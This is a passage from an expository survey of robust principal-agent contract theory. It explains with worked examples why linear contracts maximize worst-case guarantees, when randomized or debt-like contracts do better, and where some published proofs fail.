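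The two-point proof does not carry over to two tasks, where the possible results might fill a rectangle. Many different weightings of the four corners give the same average, and a plane usually cannot pass through the payments at all four. The new proof instead builds a distribution to suit each contract. The method can be shown with one task, where results range from 0 to 10, effort a costs the agent a²/20, and the principal offers a bonus of 3 for any result of 5 or more.

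The first step is to find the highest payment the agent could expect from each effort level under any compatible distribution. This maximum, as a function of effort, is called the concave envelope of the contract, w̄(a). For example, the highest expected payment for effort 4 is 2.4, which occurs if the effort yields 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The envelope here is 0.6a up to an effort of 5 and stays at 3 above that.

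The second step is to find the effort that maximizes w̄(a) − c(a), which is 5 in the example. Just below 5, extra effort adds 0.6 per unit to the envelope and about 0.5 per unit to the cost. Beyond 5, only the cost rises. At the maximum there is always a straight line (a plane or hyperplane when there are several tasks) that lies on or above the contract everywhere, touches the envelope at that point and has a slope equal to the marginal cost of effort. In the example, this line is 0.5 + 0.5x. An agent paid according to this line would also choose effort 5, so the paper calls 5 a self-inducing action.

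The line touches the original contract at one or more results, and some weighted average of these equals the self-inducing effort. The third step is to let that effort produce only these results. In the example, the line and the contract meet only at 5, so effort 5 always yields 5. The bonus contract then pays the agent 3 for effort 5, which is the most any distribution could give him. Other effort levels pay no more than the envelope, so he prefers effort 5. The line would also pay him 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 for the same effort.

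If the principal values effort a at a, she earns 2 from either contract under this distribution, so the bonus contract can guarantee her at most 2. The linear contract guarantees her 2, because it earns her that much under every other distribution as well. The bonus contract's guarantee is actually zero, because under some distributions the agent does nothing. Suppose efforts below 5 always yield exactly their average, and higher efforts yield either 10 or a result just short of 5. No effort then earns the agent enough to cover its cost.

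The last step removes the fixed sum. Paying 0.5x induces the same effort for 2.5 instead of 3, so it guarantees the principal 2.5. With several tasks, the rate for each result equals the marginal cost of that task at the self-inducing effort. Any affine contract that induces this effort costs at least as much as this linear one if the agent could also scale all his efforts down in proportion and pay at a result of zero cannot be negative.

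Unlike the two-point proof for one task, this proof does not identify a single distribution that is least favourable for every contract, because the distribution changes with the contract.

### Several principals and teams

Several principals may share one agent, as when manufacturers sell through the same shop. For any set of contracts, *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* constructs a set of affine contracts that gives every principal at least as large a guarantee as the original contracts did. The proof applies the previous steps to the total payment, then divides the resulting line or plane among the principals. With d tasks, at most d + 1 results are needed to average out to the self-inducing effort. An affine contract has d + 1 coefficients, so each principal can match her old payments at those results. Only the total payment has to be non-negative, so one principal may charge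 the agent while another pays him.

This theorem leaves open whether the principals would settle on such contracts, since each might gain by changing her own. The paper finds an equilibrium in linear contracts for costs that are homogeneous of degree k, meaning that doubling every effort multiplies the cost by 2^k. With n principals, the agent works until his marginal cost reaches 1/(n(k − 1) + 1) of their combined marginal benefit, whereas efficient effort would make the two equal. For quadratic costs, the fraction is a half with one principal, a third with two and a quarter with three. Each principal relies partly on the others to motivate the agent, and making the contracts robust does not prevent this.

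In a team, one principal pays several agents whose joint output has a known average for each combination of efforts. Here the agents don't know the full distribution either. The paper looks for combinations of efforts that are equilibria under every distribution compatible with these averages, so that no agent would want to change his effort whichever distribution is true. It assumes that output is zero if any agent does nothing, and that average output is below the highest possible output even at maximum effort. If any agent's contract is not affine, the only such equilibrium is zero effort by everyone. For any other combination, some compatible distribution would let an agent with non-affine pay work slightly less without lowering his expected pay.

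The paper interprets this as ambiguity aversion driving agents towards zero effort, which is more than the theorem proves. Requiring an equilibrium to hold under every distribution is a very demanding standard, and failing to meet it doesn't mean that people would stop working. Agents who each maximize their worst-case pay might settle on positive effort, a possibility the theorem does not address.

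### What a straight line costs when the distribution is known

A principal who does know the distribution may lose a great deal by insisting on a linear contract. Dütting and colleagues show that with n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one, and no more. Their construction gives each action a single certain outcome, so the outcome reveals the action. Outcomes grow by a constant factor 1/ε, where ε is small, and costs grow almost as fast. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the numbers are:

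| Action | Outcome | Cost | Surplus | Smallest share that induces it | Principal's profit from that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

The best contract pays 996.3 for an outcome of 1,000 and nothing for any other, and it earns the principal 3.7. A linear contract gives the agent the same share of the outcome whichever action he takes, so the share must be large enough to make him prefer a costlier action to the cheaper ones. Each step up to a costlier action requires the principal to give away so much of the larger outcome that she keeps only 1. As ε shrinks towards zero, the best contract's profit approaches 4, or n in general, while the linear contract's stays at 1.

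The same reasoning shows why the ratio cannot exceed n. At the smallest share that moves the agent from one action to the next, he is indifferent between the two, so the principal receives all the extra surplus. That extra surplus is at most her profit from the higher action at that share, which is at most her profit from the best linear contract. The largest surplus is the sum of at most n such increases, so it is at most n times her profit from the best linear contract, and no contract can earn her more than the largest surplus.

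Large losses occur only in the unusual case where there are many actions and both their average outcomes and their costs vary widely. If the largest average outcome is less than eight times the smallest, the ratio is at most 6 however many actions there are. In general, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the range of average outcomes, and a similar bound applies to the range of costs. Few real jobs resemble the example in the table, where the agent has to spend 996.3 to create a surplus of 3.7.

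Dütting and colleagues reach the same ratio with more familiar outcome distributions, which have only three outcomes and likelihood ratios that rise with the outcome. All actions produce mainly the two lower outcomes, but the best action has a tiny probability δ of producing a third, slightly above the second. The principal pays only for that third outcome, at the action's cost divided by δ, and collects nearly all the surplus. She must know δ precisely to set this payment. They also show that a principal who can use any monotone contract can still fall short by a factor close to n − 1.

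In the known-means model, the best linear contract's profit is also the most the principal can guarantee. The ratio is therefore also the factor by which her profit could exceed her guarantee if she learned the distribution.

For smoother problems, *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* gives an exact formula for the share of the largest surplus that the principal earns with the best linear contract. This is a stricter standard than comparing her earnings with the best contract's profit. If the principal's benefit is homogeneous of degree k_u and the agent's cost is homogeneous of degree k_c, the share is k_c^(−k_u/(k_c − k_u)). For quadratic costs and a benefit that grows with the square root of effort, it is about 79 percent. In the earlier one-task example, where the benefit is proportional to effort, the principal gets 2.5 out of a possible 5.

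### Unknown noise that the agent can see

Another attraction of linear contracts is that they pay the agent the same amount for each extra unit of output, however much he has already produced. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, ask whether this property can justify using them. In their model, output is y = x + ε, where x is effort and ε is a shock. The agent sees the shock before choosing his effort, like a builder who learns of delays before deciding how hard to push his crew. The principal sees only y, and knows only that the shock averages zero and lies between a and b.

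With a share α, the agent works until his marginal cost equals α, whatever the shock. Carroll and Meng call any contract that induces the same effort after every shock reliable. If shocks have no upper bound, a reliable contract has the largest guarantee, which is the maximum over x of

x − c(x) + a c′(x).

Since a is negative, the last term is the price of not seeing the shock.

Yet this best contract is not linear. An agent who exerts the intended effort x* always produces at least a + x*, so the principal can cut payments for output below that level without reducing the agent's effort. One of the best contracts pays nothing up to a threshold and then a fixed share of anything above it. For example, if effort costs x²/2 over the relevant range and shocks are never below −0.25, this contract guarantees the principal 0.28, compared with 0.14 under the best linear contract.

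The principal gains from the threshold because effort shifts output by a fixed amount, so output below a + x* proves that the agent did less than she wanted. She knows less in the known-means model, where high effort might sometimes produce the lowest outcome and a threshold could therefore leave the agent unpaid for his work.

The least favourable shock distribution is exponential, starting at a, whereas the two-point distribution of the known-means model puts no probability on outcomes between the extremes. Under the exponential, the principal has no reason to want more effort after some shocks than after others. The exponential also maximizes entropy here, so a principal who prepares for the worst case assumes the same noise as one who maximizes entropy.

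The result is sensitive to the bounds on shocks. If shocks have a finite upper bound, the best contract induces more effort after better shocks and reaches the efficient level only after the best one. If shocks have neither an upper nor a lower bound, no contract guarantees any profit. Carroll and Meng acknowledge that their case for reliable contracts seems to depend on a very particular combination of assumptions.

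### When the agent is unsure too

In the one-task theorem and in Carroll and Meng's model, only the principal is uncertain. In *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts* (Dumav and Khan 2019), neither party is sure what an action leads to. Each links every action to a set of possible outcome distributions and judges the action by the worst one. The agent may know more, in which case his sets lie inside the principal's, but the principal does not know how much smaller they are. Both know all the actions and their costs.

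Dumav and Khan argue that linear contracts suit this situation because the distribution with the lowest average outcome is then the worst one for both the principal and the agent. With another contract, the agent may fear the outcomes that pay him badly while the principal fears the ones that cost her most. They conclude from this that a linear contract always has the largest guarantee.

The observation about fears is correct, but the conclusion fails in a simple case, adapted from an example by Dütting and colleagues. Outcomes can range from 0 to 3. The agent can take a free action that yields between 1 and 1.001, or an action that costs him 4/3 and yields between 2.999 and 3. Neither party knows more than that. If the principal pays 1.34 for outcomes of at least 2.999, with payments falling quickly to zero below that, the agent takes the costly action and she is certain of about 1.66. A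 linear contract also pays him for the outcome of the free action, so inducing the costly one takes a share of about two-thirds and leaves her just under 1. The best linear contract therefore pays him nothing and guarantees her 1.

The proof goes wrong where it replaces the original contract with an affine one. Dumav and Khan argue that the agent would switch only to an action with higher worst-case pay, which would also be better for the principal. They overlook that he might switch to a less costly action with lower pay, because the affine contract pays more for that action than the original did. Both parties also face far less uncertainty in this case than in the known-means model. In that model, the costly action might yield nothing, so the principal can no longer rely on a payment for outcomes close to 3.

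## What scheme has the best worst case when the agent may have unknown actions?

The principal knows all of the agent's actions in the known-means model, but in Carroll's unknown-actions model the agent may also have actions she knows nothing about.

Carroll begins with an example of how the principal can protect herself without knowing all the agent's possible actions. Suppose she pays the agent one third of output and knows of an action that would give him an expected payoff of 400 after his costs. He may have a better action she doesn't know about, but he won't choose one worth less than 400 to him, so his expected pay is at least 400. She keeps twice what he is paid, so her expected profit is at least 800 whatever he does.

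Carroll proves that some linear contract gives the principal the largest worst-case guarantee, as long as at least one known action yields more on average than it costs. The theorem compares only contracts without a random element, and a principal who chooses her contract at random can sometimes guarantee more.

### How a share becomes a guarantee

Let the agent receive a share α of the outcome. His assured payoff U(α) is the highest value of αR − c among the known actions, where R = E[y] is an action's average outcome and c is its cost. Unknown actions can only add to his options, and costs are never negative, so

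expected pay ≥ expected pay − cost ≥ U(α).

For every unit she pays him, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α. Her expected profit is therefore at least

[(1 − α)/α] U(α).

She can't be sure of more than this, because the agent might have a free action whose average outcome is barely above U(α)/α. In the standing example, she knows of low effort, which is free and yields 1 on average, and high effort, which costs him 1 and yields 5. If these are his only actions, giving him a 25 percent share guarantees her 3.75. Each action is then worth 0.25 to him after the cost of effort. If he also has a free action with an average outcome of 1.01, he prefers it, and her profit drops to about 0.76. By the formula, her guarantee is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, less than the 1 she is sure of if she pays him nothing.

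A share of 44.7 percent does better. High effort is then worth 1.24 to the agent, and her guarantee is 1.53. She keeps less of each unit, but his higher assured payoff rules out more of the actions that would hurt her.

### Why a straight line is best

Contracts that reward particular outcomes can fail badly in this model. In case (b) of the standing example, the best contract for a fully informed principal pays 1 for an outcome of 5 and nothing otherwise, so both known actions give the agent a payoff of zero. Suppose he also has a free action that yields 5 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. He prefers it because it pays him 0.001 on average, and the principal's profit is then close to zero.

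Carroll's proof starts with any contract w whose guarantee is positive and at least as large as the guarantee from paying nothing, and replaces it with a linear contract that guarantees at least as much. On a graph of w's payments against outcomes, every action the agent might have corresponds to a point, with its average outcome on the horizontal axis and its average payment on the vertical axis. These points fill the convex hull of the plotted contract, the smallest convex region that contains it.

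The agent will take only actions that pay him at least his assured payoff under w, so the principal can ignore the part of the hull below that height. Let Q be the remaining point where average outcome minus average payment is smallest. Q lies on the left-hand edge of the hull, at the height of the assured payoff, and the difference at Q is the guarantee of w.

The supporting line is a straight line that touches the hull at Q and lies on or above the contract everywhere. Its slope must be less than one. The principal's profit at Q is positive, so a line through Q with a slope of one or more would be below zero at an outcome of zero. It would then lie below the contract, because w pays at least zero there.

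This line defines a new contract, αx + β. It pays at least as much as w for every outcome, so the agent's assured payoff is at least as high as before. Every action now corresponds to a point on the line, and any action he is willing to take lies at Q or to the right of it. The outcome rises faster than the payment as we move right along the line, so the principal earns at least as much as at Q. The new contract therefore guarantees her at least as much as w does. As in the known-means proof, she can then drop the fixed sum β, which is never negative.

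Sometimes the original contract guarantees as much as the linear contract. In case (b), paying 2.24 only for an outcome of 5 guarantees 1.53, the same as the 44.7 percent share. The linear contract pays more for an outcome of 10, but high effort never produces that outcome, so the extra payment doesn't raise the agent's assured payoff. But if every known action other than doing nothing can produce every outcome, only linear contracts are optimal.

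### The best share

For a single known action with average outcome R and cost c, the guarantee is

[(1 − α)/α](αR − c) = R + c − αR − c/α.

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best share and the guarantee that goes with it:

α = √(c/R), guarantee = (√R − √c)².

With several known actions, the principal designs the contract around the one with the largest √R − √c. That action may not have the largest surplus. If low effort yielded 2 instead of 1, she would pay nothing and be sure of 2, even though high effort would raise the average outcome by 3 at a cost of 1. She would have to give up a large share of the outcome to motivate high effort, and she still couldn't be sure of getting it.

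The formula uses only the cost and average outcome of each known action. A principal who knows nothing else about the distributions can therefore offer the same linear contract and keep the same guarantee. Knowing less can't raise the guarantee of any other contract, so linear contracts remain best when she faces unknown distributions and unknown actions at once.

### What the result depends on

Without limited liability, the principal would sell the agent the whole project, at a price of 4 in the standing example. She couldn't guarantee herself more, since high effort may be the best action he has. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, obtain linear contracts without limited liability in a setting where the principal must work too. There the agent pays a fixed fee for a constant share of output, because the principal would have no reason to work if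 he bought the whole project.

The proof also requires a rich set of possible actions. If the principal knew that all the unknown actions resembled the known ones, the worst point might lie inside the convex hull, where no supporting line can touch it. Other contracts might then be best, and some restrictions on the agent's actions lead to debt-like contracts.

She only has to allow for one extra action, and the agent wouldn't need extraordinary abilities to have it. An alternative proof in Carroll's paper uses only extra actions that mix a known action with producing nothing. An agent would have such an action if he had found an effortless way to do the job properly on some days and did nothing on the others.

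Private benefits must be limited as well. The basic model assumes that no action has a negative cost, so the agent never enjoys an action for its own sake. If he may have an action that gives him a private benefit of up to b, the guarantee changes as if every known action cost him b more. In the standing example, a possible benefit of 1 raises the best share to 63 percent and cuts the guarantee from 1.53 to 0.68. Once the possible benefit reaches 4, the surplus from high effort, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll therefore warns against using the model where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

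Risk neutrality is a less important assumption. If both parties' utility functions are known, the best contract makes the agent's utility from pay an affine function of the principal's utility from profit. The payments are then generally nonlinear if the agent is risk-averse.

Finally, the guarantee can fail if the agent is unaware of the action the principal has in mind, even if the principal knows every action the agent can take.

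### Cost limits, outside offers and menus

One objection is that the worst case involves large outputs that cost the agent nothing, whereas a principal usually knows that good results take some effort. Carroll shows that a linear contract is still best when the principal knows a convex lower bound on the agent's cost of producing any given average output.

Suppose that in the standing example, producing any average outcome R above 1 costs the agent at least (R − 1)²/16, a curve that passes through both known actions. The best share to give the agent is then 50 percent. At that share, high effort is the agent's best choice among all the actions the bound allows, so he has no reason to switch to an unknown one. Knowing the bound raises the principal's guarantee from 1.53 to 2.5, and in many jobs such a bound seems easier to obtain than a list of everything the agent might do.

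The cost bound may also depend on other averages. If the principal knows that steady output costs more than erratic output with the same mean, the bound depends on the variance, and the best contract can be quadratic in output. If the principal observes other signals that are related to costs, such as hours worked, the best contract is affine in output and those signals.

The agent may also have an outside offer, in which case the contract must assure him a minimum payoff after costs. The principal does better to meet this minimum by raising his share than by adding a fixed wage. In the standing example, the 44.7 percent share assures him 1.24. If he requires 1.5, adding a fixed wage of 0.26 lowers her guarantee to 1.26. Raising his share to 50 percent also assures him 1.5, but guarantees her 1.5 because the larger share gives him more reason to choose productive actions.

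The principal might instead offer several contracts and let the agent, who knows his own actions, choose among them. Carroll shows that such a menu never improves her guarantee. Suppose the contract the agent would choose with only the known actions would turn out badly for her if he also had some extra action. He would then switch to another contract on the menu only if it paid him at least as much for taking that action, which would leave her no better off.

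### Beyond one principal and one agent

A company often signs with a supplier whose manager must then motivate a worker. In *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, Walton and Carroll (2022) study when linear contracts remain best for a principal who deals with an organization. They describe the organization only by the outcome distributions that the principal thinks each contract might produce, and they identify two conditions that together are sufficient for linear contracts to be best.

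Richness requires that if a contract might lead to some distribution of outcomes, it might also lead to any other distribution with the same average outcome and at least as high an average payment. So for each average outcome, the principal's worst case is the distribution with the highest average payment.

Suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every distribution that might have resulted from the old one. Responsiveness requires that any distribution that couldn't have resulted from the old contract still can't result, unless the new contract pays more for it.

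The proof takes the worst possible response to a given contract and draws a straight line from the origin through the corresponding point on the graph of average payments. The linear contract defined by this line pays at least as much as the original for distributions with a higher average outcome than that response, and no more for those with a lower one. By Responsiveness, switching to the linear contract can't lead the organization to produce less than in the original worst case. Under a linear contract, a higher average outcome also means a higher profit for the principal.

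Carroll's unknown-actions model and the known-means model satisfy both conditions. The counterexample to Dumav and Khan's theorem fails Richness because its costly action can yield only outcomes very close to 3.

Walton and Carroll apply the conditions to a chain in which the principal pays a supervisor, who in turn pays an agent. Linear contracts are best for the principal if the supervisor knows all the agent's actions. They are also best if the supervisor plans for her own worst case and knows at least as many actions as the principal does, possibly more. But if she still plans for her worst case and knows exactly as much as the principal, Responsiveness fails and a nonlinear contract can be better.

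A partial converse also holds under a somewhat stronger form of Richness. If Responsiveness fails for a pair of contracts that can't be ruled out in advance as never optimal, then there are values the principal could place on the outcomes for which some nonlinear contract has a larger guarantee than every linear one.

### Earlier explanations of linear pay

Economists had already tried to explain why linear contracts are common in practice. Hurwicz and Shapiro's 1978 case for a half share relies on quadratic effort costs. Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1987) studied an agent who adjusts his effort continuously over time and whose aversion to risk doesn't change with his wealth. The best incentives are then the same at every moment, which makes total pay linear in final output. In Peter Diamond's 1998 model, the agent chooses between two effort levels and can then pick any distribution with the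 corresponding mean at no extra cost. A linear contract is optimal there, but so are many others. Carroll's theorem needs less structure than any of these models. It doesn't justify the common practice of assuming that the principal knows everything and then restricting her to linear contracts for convenience, because the best share depends on what she knows. In the standing example, it is 25 percent when she knows all the actions and 44.7 percent when she doesn't.

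### Why a coin toss can help

Carroll's Proposition 1 shows that when the best share is positive, the principal could earn more than her guarantee under any technology (a complete set of actions for the agent) if she knew it. In that case, this rules out a simpler proof of Carroll's theorem based on finding one technology so bad that she couldn't. The two-outcome proof for the known-means model works in much that way.

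The standing example shows why. Under the 44.7 percent share, the principal's profit is 1.24 times the agent's expected pay, which equals his payoff plus the cost of his action. His payoff is at least 1.24, so her profit can be close to 1.53 only if the action costs him almost nothing. The worst case is a free action with an average outcome of about 2.76. If she knew about this action, she could pay him nothing and keep the 2.76. If the action costs him something, she earns more than 1.53 under the original contract. So whatever the technology, a principal who knew it could earn more than 1.53, by at least some fixed margin.

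The principal's guarantee is low because the worst technology is tailored to the one contract she offers. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that she can raise it by tossing a coin between the best share and a slightly smaller one, provided the best share is positive. She offers the agent whichever contract the coin selects, and he then chooses his action.

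Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between a share of 44.7 percent and one of 34.7 percent. To attract him, a free action must have an average outcome of at least 2.12 under the smaller share and 2.76 under the larger. If both actions are available for free, he takes the better one under either share, so the worst case for output is still 2.76. But half the time she pays less for it, which raises her guarantee to about 1.67.

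An opponent choosing the technology could try to prevent this by making the better action so costly that the agent would avoid it under the smaller share. But that action would then need a higher average outcome to attract him under the larger share. When the two shares are close, the principal gains more from that higher outcome than she loses under the smaller share.

### The best mixture

*Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) finds the best mixture of contracts and its guarantee. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines that work with an independent paper by Kambhampati, Juuso Toikka and Rakesh Vohra.

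The joint paper first shows that replacing every contract in a finite mixture with a linear one, while keeping the probabilities, does at least as well as the original mixture. The difficulty is that an action the opponent designs for one contract is also available under the others, so the opponent must make sure that each contract leads the agent to the action meant for it. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the constraints that matter never need to form a cycle. One can therefore start with a contract whose action does not tempt the agent under any other contract, replace it with a linear one, and repeat until all the contracts are linear.

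The principal then only has to decide how often to offer each share. For a given technology, let e(α) be the average outcome of the action the agent chooses when his share is α. If his share rises by a small amount dα, his best payoff rises by e(α)dα. With a share of zero, his payoff is at most zero. For any share a, then,

∫₀ᵃ e(α) dα ≥ U(a).

At a share α, the principal's profit is (1 − α)e(α). Suppose she draws the share from between 0 and a, with a probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α). The factor 1 − α then cancels, and her expected profit is proportional to the integral above, which is at least U(a). The density must integrate to one, so it is 1/[−(1 − α) ln(1 − a)], and her guarantee is

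U(a) / [−ln(1 − a)].

She chooses the upper limit a to maximize this expression. The probability of a share no larger than α is then ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − a), so a alone describes the whole mixture. As in Carroll's original example, the guarantee comes from the payoff the agent can assure himself, here at the highest share she might offer.

With one known action, U(a) = aR − c. Setting the derivative to zero gives

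a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) = c/R, guarantee = R(1 − a).

For high effort in the standing example, c/R = 0.2, so a is about 0.56 and the guarantee is 5 × 0.44 = 2.19. This is 43 percent more than the 1.53 that the best single contract guarantees. Low effort doesn't change the result, because at a share of 56 percent it is worth less to the agent than high effort. The average share in the mixture is 32 percent, but 28 percent of the time the agent gets more than 44.7 percent.

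No other mixture can guarantee more, because one technology holds the principal to v = 2.19 whatever she offers. The agent can produce any average outcome up to v for free, and any average outcome e between v and 5 at a cost of

e − v − v ln(e/v).

At e = 5 the cost is 1, so this technology includes high effort. The marginal cost is 1 − v/e. With a share α of up to 56 percent, the agent works until the marginal cost equals α, so e = v/(1 − α), and the principal earns v at any share in this range. A share above 56 percent costs her more without raising output.

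A nonlinear contract doesn't help her either. The agent can mix any action with producing nothing and save some of the cost. To keep him from scaling down his output like this, she must pay him at least the marginal cost times e, which is e − v, so she keeps at most v.

Menus of contracts, even random ones, do no better under the same technology, which answers two questions that Carroll left open. Randomizing also eliminates the gap behind his Proposition 1, because a principal who doesn't know the technology can then guarantee 2.19, the most that one who knew it could be sure of getting.

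The gain from randomizing depends on how costly the known action is relative to its average outcome:

| Cost as a share of average outcome | Best single share | Guarantee of best single share | Highest share in mixture | Guarantee of mixture | Ratio of guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 30.6% | 56% | 43.9% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 71% | 8.6% | 81% | 18.7% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.3% | 98% | 2.0% | 7.8 |

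Both guarantees are percentages of the known action's average outcome. As the action's cost approaches that average, the proportional gain from randomizing grows without limit, but both guarantees approach zero. The difference between them is greatest when the cost is about a fifth of the average outcome, where it is only about 13 percent of that outcome.

Randomizing can help even when the best single contract pays nothing. Kambhampati and colleagues give an example with two known actions. One is free and yields 1.25 on average, and the other costs the agent 1 and yields 4. Paying nothing guarantees the principal 1.25, which is the most any single contract can guarantee. The best mixture, with shares of up to 62 percent, guarantees 1.53. The agent gains too, because he almost always gets a positive share. Peng and Tang extend the method to teams, where one random draw scales every member's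 share together, and this again guarantees more than any contract without randomizing.

### Can a cautious principal count on the draw?

The gain from randomizing depends on when the worst case is determined. If an opponent chooses the technology after seeing which contract the principal has drawn, he can tailor it to that contract, and randomizing doesn't help. Kambhampati notes that a cautious principal may reasonably think about her uncertainty this way. In that case, Carroll's single linear contract remains the best choice.

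Kambhampati and colleagues argue the opposite when the uncertainty concerns a physical process, such as which production methods are feasible. A draw made just before the principal presents the contract can't change what the agent is able to do. This is persuasive for a worker whose skills and methods are already fixed, but less so when the worry is that he will study the contract for loopholes, because the actions he discovers may then depend on its terms.

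Randomizing also requires the principal to keep the contract she draws. Suppose the draw in the standing example produces a share of 10 percent. On its own, this contract guarantees only 0.90, so a principal who worked out her worst case again would want to discard it and offer 44.7 percent. Kambhampati and colleagues say that she doesn't need to commit herself to the draw, because every contract in the mixture earns her the same under the worst technology. That is true if she still assumes that technology after the draw, but not if she reconsiders which technology would be worst for the contract she drew.

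The agent must know his actual share before he chooses what to do. Making the draw after he acts wouldn't work, because a risk-neutral agent who knew only the probabilities would treat the mixture as a single contract with the average share.

A firm with many similar agents could instead give them different shares, and its average profit would be close to the expected profit the theory guarantees. In the running example, some agents would receive more than half of what they produce and others almost nothing for the same work. The model leaves out how they would react to this difference.

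## When is a monotone scheme better than a linear one?

Linear contracts have the best guarantee in the known-means model and, among deterministic contracts, in Carroll's unknown-actions model. A principal who knows more can usually do better, because a linear contract also pays for output that is weak evidence of effort. If she knows the outcome distributions and high outcomes are good evidence of effort, she should pay only above a threshold. Most of the literature also requires the contract to be doubly monotone, so that neither side gains by falsifying the outcome. Under that requirement, the agent keeps all output above a fixed sum. This scheme can also have the best guarantee if the principal can rule out some of the unknown actions that Carroll allows.

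### Why theorists restrict the contract

Under a doubly monotone contract, one extra unit of output raises the agent's pay by between zero and one unit. Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics*, explain the problems that arise without this property in a start-up, between an investor (the principal) and an entrepreneur (the agent).

If the agent's pay falls as profit rises, he may destroy some of the profit, or the principal may add her own cash to make the profit look larger. If his pay rises faster than profit, she keeps less as profit rises. She then gains by sabotaging the project or understating its results, and he gains by secretly borrowing money to inflate them.

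These reasons depend on someone being able to tamper with the outcome. They are weak when a court or an outside auditor determines the outcome, and the principal may then do better with a contract that isn't doubly monotone.

### Innes's two results

In 1990, Robert Innes found the best contract both with and without this restriction. Both parties are risk-neutral and have limited liability, so the payment w(x) lies between 0 and the outcome x. The agent chooses effort a from a continuous range, and the likelihood ratio rises with the outcome. The derivation uses the first-order approach.

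As with two actions, a unit of expected pay gives the agent the most incentive at the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. The principal therefore starts with the highest outcomes and raises each payment to its limit before moving to a lower outcome, until the incentive is strong enough. The result is a live-or-die contract, which gives the agent nothing below some threshold and the entire outcome above it.

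Double monotonicity rules out the jump at the threshold. The principal can now choose only the slope of the contract at each point, between 0 and 1. Raising the slope at an outcome z raises the payment for every outcome above z by the same amount. Let F(z|a) be the probability of an outcome no higher than z, and let F_a be the rate at which this probability changes with effort. Adding 1 to all payments above z costs the principal 1 − F on average and adds −F_a to the agent's marginal return to effort. Per unit of cost, the incentive is

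r(z) = −F_a(z|a) / [1 − F(z|a)].

This is the average likelihood ratio of the outcomes above z, so it rises with z whenever the likelihood ratio rises with the outcome. The principal therefore sets the slope to 1 for outcomes above some level D and to 0 below it. The agent gets max(x − D, 0) and the principal gets min(x, D), so the principal holds debt with a face value of D and the agent keeps what remains after repaying it. The same argument applies if the agent designs the contract and must promise an investor a certain return.

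For example, suppose output has an exponential distribution with mean a, and effort costs the agent a²/2. The largest possible surplus is 0.5, at an effort of 1. Three contracts compare as follows:

| What the agent gets | Effort | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Half of output (the best linear contract) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Everything above 0.74 (the best doubly monotone contract) | 0.74 | 0.47 |
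| All output if it reaches 1.68, otherwise nothing | 1.04 | 0.50 |

The debt contract earns the principal almost twice as much as the linear one. The live-or-die contract earns her nearly the whole surplus, but it also makes fraud profitable. An agent who has produced 1.67 gets nothing, but if he borrows 0.01 for a day, he collects 1.68 and is 1.67 better off after repaying the loan. The principal could gain the same amount through sabotage, by destroying 0.01 of output when it is 1.68, since she keeps nothing at that level but keeps all of it at 1.67.

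Debt gives the entrepreneur strong incentives but makes his income risky. Dewatripont and colleagues point out that debt is therefore no longer the best contract in Innes's model if the entrepreneur is risk-averse. Debt can still be the best initial contract if the investor sees his effort, even though she cannot prove it in court, and the parties can renegotiate before the outcome is known. The debt first motivates the entrepreneur, and the parties then replace it with a contract that shares the risk better. When the entrepreneur has all the bargaining power in the renegotiation, no other doubly monotone initial contract does better than debt.

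### When debt is no longer best

Debt can be best even if the likelihood ratio does not always rise. *The Form of Incentive Contracts* (Poblete and Spulber, 2011) shows that only the critical ratio, r(z), has to rise. This is the same as requiring that effort lower the hazard rate, the probability density of an outcome given that the outcome is at least that high.

Their result also identifies when debt is the wrong contract. Suppose again that the outcome is 0, 5 or 10, and consider three ways in which effort might help:

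- Effort turns some outcomes of 5 into outcomes of 10. The likelihood ratio is then lower at 5 than at 0, so it doesn't rise throughout, but the critical ratio does. The principal should pay only for the step from 5 to 10, which is a debt contract.
- Effort turns some outcomes of 0 into outcomes of 5. The critical ratio falls, and the best contract is a capped bonus, which pays for the step from 0 to 5 and nothing extra for an outcome of 10.
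- Effort raises the chance of getting a positive outcome without changing how often it is 5 rather than 10. The critical ratio is constant, and a linear contract is as good as any other doubly monotone contract.

When output depends on effort and luck, the critical ratio is the hazard rate of luck multiplied by the amount of luck that a unit of effort can replace. Poblete and Spulber expect this product to rise in most cases, which would make debt the usual solution. They expect capped bonuses where effort matters most when luck is bad, as it might for a caretaker whose job is to prevent breakdowns.

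### Does maximum entropy make the restriction unnecessary?

Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás claim that maximum entropy leads to debt without assuming anything about the shape of the contract. In their Proposition 3, the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, and output follows one of the maximum-entropy distributions from their basic model. If the proposition were right, the parties' ignorance of the distribution would make the monotonicity restriction unnecessary for deriving debt.

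In their proof, they first show that effort lowers the hazard rate, since the likelihood ratio rises with output under these distributions. They then cite the published version of Poblete and Spulber's article for the conclusion that the best contract is debt.

The first step is correct, but the second reintroduces the restriction. Poblete and Spulber consider only feasible contracts, which by their definition are doubly monotone. They explain that the principal's problem is linear in the slope of the contract, so it is not well defined unless the slope is bounded. The proof therefore relies on the assumption that the proposition is supposed to avoid.

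The exponential example above is a counterexample to the proposition as stated. The exponential distribution maximizes entropy for a given mean, and the live-or-die contract respects limited liability yet earns the principal more than the best debt contract. The proposition concerns discrete outcomes rather than continuous output, but the numbers are almost the same if the outcomes are close enough together. When the outcomes are far apart, the restriction may not matter, as in the standing example, where maximum entropy gives an option-like contract even without the restriction.

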